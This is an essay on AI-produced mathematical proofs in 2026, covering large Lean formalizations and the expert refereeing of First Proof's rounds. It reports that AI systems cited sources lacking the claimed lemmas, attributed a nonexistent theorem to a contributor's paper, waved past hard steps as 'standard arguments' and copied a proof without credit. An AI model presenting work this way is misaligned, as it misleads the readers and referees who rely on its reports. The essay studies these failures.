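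In August 2026, a team of Claude agents wrote a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Anthropic announced the proof in September. It has 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib. One researcher gave the agents occasional instructions, such as which theorem to finish next. A comparator confirmed that the theorem they proved matched Mathlib's statement of it, so no one had to trust the agents' version. In a smaller project, Anthropic's researchers needed only three consumer Claude subscriptions and three days to complete a proof of the theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

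In October the company Axiom Math released a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite systems of symmetries. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages. At forty hours a page, formalizing it would take about 300 work-years, and possibly longer, since research papers are much denser than textbooks. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), its staff directed dozens of agents that finished in 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the work exposed a problem in a published argument, which they avoided by taking another route.

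So the objection about human effort no longer applies to writing proofs, but it still partly applies to checking statements. Axiom's theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions, including those of the 26 "sporadic" groups that fit no general pattern. Buzzard wrote in November that he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of these groups carefully. He considers the proof's existence the strongest evidence that the statement is right. A proof rules out definitions that omit a sporadic group, since the theorem would then be false, but not definitions that let in groups that don't belong, since the theorem would then be weaker than intended but still provable. Even so, the 5,600 lines are about 0.013% of the code, and a few specialists could read them.

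The objection about coverage has also weakened. FrontierMath Erdős can include only conjectures that Mathlib's definitions, or short additions to them, can express. This limit suits Erdős's questions about numbers and graphs better than problems in modern geometry. In November Axiom released a Lean version of a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry. Anyone can import its definitions into new proofs, according to Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*. Benchmark makers could use them to state many more problems, if somebody checks the definitions first.

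Some experts doubt the quality of code produced at this speed. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, describe a project on sphere packing in which people found it easier to rewrite AI-written code from scratch than to clean it up. They expect the Fermat proof to have little lasting value, because mathematicians want formal libraries they can understand and build on. A clumsy proof does no harm in grading, which depends only on the verdict, but clumsy definitions are a bigger problem because people have to read them.

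A low score may also reflect the cost of formalizing background theory. A model may find a correct argument but run out of money while proving standard results that Mathlib lacks. The Fermat proof took about six billion output tokens, which a $300 budget would cover only at five cents per million, far below the price of a frontier model. Some of the 66 conjectures that Astra failed to settle at launch may therefore have been beyond its formalization budget rather than its mathematical ability. Better libraries would reduce this problem, so scores might rise even if the models didn't improve.

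Another limit is that FrontierMath Erdős gives credit only for a proof or disproof. If someone proved that an Erdős conjecture implies a famous unsolved one, such as the Collatz conjecture, mathematicians would often accept that as a resolution for now. Lean could check such a proof, but it would earn no credit. To give credit automatically, Adamczewski and Bloom would have to decide in advance which implications are worth proving.

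## Proofs that only experts can referee

Someone has to read a prose proof even when the theorem is known to be true, because a bad argument can reach a true conclusion. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) describe a problem in which four AI systems had to determine whether a certain order-reversing symmetry of one structure extends to a larger one. Three correctly answered yes. All three would have received full marks if graded against an answer key, but the expert referees passed none of them, because each proof had a serious gap.

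A correct proof to compare against is often little help. Another problem was whether a randomly disturbed heat equation can have more than one long-run equilibrium. The mathematicians who set the problem had needed four to five weeks to prove that the equation cannot. A system called ProofCouncil took a different route and proved a stronger intermediate result. The three referees rated its proof essentially flawless, but they had to judge it as new mathematics.

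When no expert reads the proofs, a grader can compare only the statements. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that its own system solved nine of ten research problems. A language model graded the results by comparing them with the published answers, and the paper warns that these grades are not reviews of the proofs.

### Three rounds of First Proof

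All these problems come from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians contribute questions from their own research whose answers they have not yet published. In the first round, an informal trial, eleven mathematicians posted ten questions on 5 February 2026 and kept the answers encrypted for about a week. The known proofs were at most five pages long. Anyone could try the questions with any system, and by 13 February OpenAI had published its models' attempts at all ten in *First Proof?* (2026). Mathematicians discussed the solutions on a message board, but nobody graded them formally. According to Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact*, some were nearly impossible to vet, and it was sometimes hard to tell how much of the work people had done.

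For the second round, in June, the organisers ran the systems themselves. The ten new problems had known proofs of at most eight pages. Each system had 24 hours, no human help and up to 12 pages per solution. Thirty specialists, three for each problem, then met at Harvard for two days. Two or three specialists read each solution, which they knew only by a random animal name. The editors gave every solution one of four grades.

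| Grade | Meaning | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | any remaining objections are about style | 5 |
| Minor revisions | a few errors that are easy to correct, or poor writing or citations | 12 |
| Major revisions | a flaw that would take significant work to repair | 3 |
| Reject | a strategy that may not be salvageable | 19 |

The first two grades counted as a pass. When referees asked how to tell minor revisions from major ones, the organisers told them to call an error minor if they were so sure a specialist could fix it that nobody would need to review the correction.

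ProofCouncil, which a team from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University built mainly on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, received passing grades on six problems. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone and a system from UCLA each passed five, and a system from Princeton passed one. In *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, Howlett (2026) gives the best score as "six or seven" and attributes the uncertainty to the murky boundary between grades. The editors' decisions suggest a simpler reason. ProofCouncil submitted nothing for one problem because OpenAI's servers kept returning errors, and the editors thought it would plausibly have solved that one too.

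The third round in October had five systems and about 30 referees. It was double-blind, and the referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. Correctness scores ranged from −1 to 1, and a solution counted as correct at 0.5 or above. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* gives these scores from the organisers' report.

| System | Base model | Correct solutions, out of 10 |
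|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

The negative scores were meant to discourage bluffing. If a correct proof earns 1, a wrong one −1 and no answer 0, a system that estimates its chance of being right as q has an expected score of 2q − 1 if it submits, so it gains by submitting only if q is above one half. Siege withheld five solutions, and three of the five it submitted were correct. The table counts only correct solutions, so it treats a wrong proof the same as no answer and gives Siege no credit for withholding.

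Ten problems are too few to separate the leaders. Even if ProofCouncil solved the seven problems Astra solved and two more, both extra problems would go to the same system half the time by chance if the two systems were equally good. Astra's lead over Humanize, seven to zero, is much too large to be chance. First Proof (2026) reports that every Humanize submission contained major errors.

### How often the referees disagreed

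In the second round, according to the editors' summaries, the referees agreed on the grade for at least 22 of the 39 solutions and clearly split on two. For most of the others, the summaries describe the referees' comments but don't give each referee's grade.

One split was between "essentially flawless" and "minor revisions", because one of the two referees found the wording of a correct proof hard to understand in places. The other split concerned ProofCouncil's solution to the symmetry problem, which depended on a claim it attributed to the literature. The solution cited two sources for the claim, but one covered only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the claim was probably true and spent a long time looking for a proof, but decided that proving it would take substantial work. They debated whether the solution needed major revisions or deserved rejection.

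In both cases the editors chose the lower grade. Neither choice affected the scores, since the first solution passed and the second failed either way.

This is good agreement for expert judgment, but the referees could consult one another to clarify the mathematics, though not to decide what grade to give. Many of the decisions were also easy, because several of the rejected solutions were explicitly marked as incomplete and others were attempts to prove something false.

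### A proof that rested on a false lemma

The third problem in the June round shows how a proof can look sound and still fail. Suppose several coins each land heads with probability p, and their weights add up to 1. On average, the coins that land heads have a total weight of p. The problem is to find all values of p for which their total weight is at least p with probability at least p, whatever the individual weights.

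Take p = 0.4 and three coins of weight 1/3. At least two must land heads to reach 0.4, and the chance of that is

3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352,

which is below 0.4, so the claim fails for this p. Other examples rule out every value above 1/3 except 1/2 and 1. The hard part is to show that no choice of weights breaks the claim when p is small. The contributors, Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, managed this only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, by connecting the question to a conjecture that mathematicians have partly solved over almost 40 years. They suspect that covering everything up to 1/3 may be as hard as solving that conjecture completely.

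ChatGPT 5.5 Pro gave a purported solution for the whole range up to 1/3. It used a lemma that compares any weighted sum with a plain average. A second lemma was supposed to handle plain averages, where the weights are equal and the probabilities follow the binomial formula. The referees found the rest of the argument straightforward and apparently correct. But the sources cited for the two lemmas don't contain them, and even a slightly weaker version of the first would imply a form of Csóka's conjecture, which is still open. The UCLA system's solution also relied on a comparison lemma, and the referees found an explicit counterexample to it.

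Both solutions relied on a cited lemma that contained the whole difficulty of the problem. A reader who trusted the citations could have accepted both solutions. ProofCouncil claimed much less. It proved the inequality for p = 1/k and, when k is at least 6, for p = 2/k. The second result appears to be new. All three referees asked only for minor revisions, so this answer, the most modest of the four, was the only one to pass.

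Abouzaid and colleagues describe a recurring pattern in which the solutions covered routine steps in meticulous detail and hurried over the hardest ones, often with an appeal to "standard arguments" or to a paper that doesn't contain the result. In one case ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem that was essentially the problem itself and deduced the answer from it. It attributed the theorem to an earlier paper by the problem's contributor, but that paper contains no such theorem.

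Its mistake on the heat equation was subtler. The proof needed a theorem to hold everywhere without exception, but the theorem it cited holds only *almost* everywhere. For example, a number picked at random between 0 and 1 is almost certain to be irrational, but 1/2 is an exception. The editors thought a non-expert would have trouble finding the error.

### How long the reading takes

Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Howlett that grading an AI's solution is "kind of a painful, thankless task". Peer review of a typical proof takes half a year or more. First Proof cut this to two days by putting all the referees in one place.

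With thirty referees working for two days, each of the 39 solutions got about 1.5 referee-days, or 12 hours if a working day has eight. In October, the same number of referees spent two days on 45 solutions, or about 1.3 referee-days each. GPT-6 Astra had produced its ten solutions for $36.

Poor writing accounts for some of this time. In June, one referee found the technical steps of a correct proof so interleaved and unmotivated that it was "quite difficult to check line-by-line". Another solution was so pedantic that the referees lost the train of thought. No solution to the two most geometrical problems included a figure, though readers in those fields rely on figures. A referee estimated that an expert would need between two days and a week to rewrite one proof that had a sound approach. The writing was still weak in October, when a third of ProofCouncil's solutions had negative average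 scores for exposition.

### When proofs arrive faster than referees

On 6 October 2026, two days before the third round's referees met, OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. It withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error, Retraction Watch reported. According to Leech and colleagues, each result took on average about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. In notes quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), OpenAI warned that some results without a formal proof "could have issues". The manuscripts credit OpenAI and name no human authors, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, so a referee with a question has no obvious person to ask.

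By the Xena Project's count, about 45% of the manuscripts came with code that a proof assistant can check, which leaves about 400 that need readers. The table estimates how long refereeing them would take at the June round's rate of 1.5 referee-days per solution. It assumes that the June solutions filled their 12-page limit, that reading time is proportional to length, and that a working year has 220 days. The manuscripts' average length is a guess, so the table shows results for three possible lengths.

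| Average length | Referee-days | Working years |
|---|---|---|
| 12 pages | 600 | 3 |
| 30 pages | 1,500 | 7 |
| 60 pages | 3,000 | 14 |

These figures are probably too low. First Proof's referees knew that a short proof existed, and most of them read several solutions to the same problem. Many of the solutions must also have been shorter than 12 pages, which would make the true time per page higher. But the rate includes the time of two or three readers per solution, and a single reader would need less than half of it.

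Even 14 working years is not much for a profession with many thousands of members, but finding the right members is harder. If 45% of the problems also have formal proofs, about 200 don't, and assigning three specialists to each would take about 600 people. First Proof needed several rounds of invitations to find 30. The estimate also covers only one release by one company, which could produce another far sooner than anyone could referee the first. Many of the papers may take a long time to read, even for the right readers. In a post that theHigherGeometer (2026) shared on Mastodon, the writer describes most or all of them as hard to read, even for experts, and asks why OpenAI hadn't used a model to rewrite them.

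Authors can reduce referees' work by having a model look for errors before anyone else reads the paper. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), Tim Gehrunger, who leads the ProofCouncil team, writes that many of his colleagues now do this. He reports that a search for counterexamples to claims in mathematics preprints found none in 36% of 656 papers from before August 2026 and none in 61% of 137 papers from August and September. The share of papers with a central claim that needed reworking fell from 6% to 1.5%, although the second figure is only two papers. The drop in errors fits Gehrunger's account, but the two groups may also differ in other ways.

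A journal can also ask authors to formalise their proofs before it looks for a referee. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) is by a mathematician whose reviewer advised him to do this. He spent months translating his argument with the help of coding agents, and exposed a gap that made the proof fail, so no referee had to find it.

### What a referee notices that a proof checker does not

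Once Lean has accepted a proof of the right statement, a referee no longer has to check its steps. But much of what First Proof's referees complained about would remain. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) points out that today's mathematical AI systems verify whether a result is correct but not whether it is new.

The most striking fault in the June round was the failure to credit earlier work. Richard Schwartz had settled how short a paper Möbius band can be for its width in a 2025 article, and one problem was a variant of that question. Three systems solved it by translating his proof. ProofCouncil's solution followed the article line by line in places and kept its terminology, even its labels B, T, D and H, but never cited it. The UCLA solution cited two older authors on the subject but not Schwartz. One referee, whose identity the editors say is easy to guess, found it "pretty shocking that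 mine is not" cited.

The editors noted that a journal would probably have rejected ProofCouncil's solution immediately. All three passed here because First Proof had told referees not to grade a correct, comprehensible solution below "minor revisions", however bad its citations, so the June pass marks measure only correctness. Separate scores in October showed that citations had improved but were still a problem. Only four of Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, compared with seven of ProofCouncil's.

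Referees also notice when a proof explains nothing. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came out in November as about 17 million lines of Lean with a short explanatory note. The code can settle whether the hypothesis is true, but nobody will learn why by reading it. Models may be able to do some of the work of judging quality. In *ProofJudge*, Caldwell (2026) gave six models pairs of versions of the same Lean code, one that Mathlib's human reviewers had sent back and one that they later accepted. The models rated the accepted version higher in 64% to 81% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. This comparison is fairly easy, since the accepted version had benefited from the reviewers' comments.

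It is even harder to check mechanically whether a proof is interesting. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) includes a reaction from Roman Sauer, who recognised a favourite trick of his in OpenAI's solutions to two problems and was stunned by how different the problems were. Only someone who knows the trick and where people normally use it would see why that is remarkable.

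One of First Proof's June problems made this kind of judgment part of the question. The task was to find a "combinatorial interpretation" of certain whole numbers, meaning a collection of objects that each number counts. For example, 2ⁿ counts the ways to choose some, all or none of n things. It also counts the whole numbers from 1 to 2ⁿ, but that is uninformative. Three systems found correct interpretations, each different from the contributors' own. The referees thought ProofCouncil's was the nicest of the three, though a little contrived, and found the other two slightly unnatural. Lean could confirm that all three collections have the right size, but not whether they are natural interpretations.
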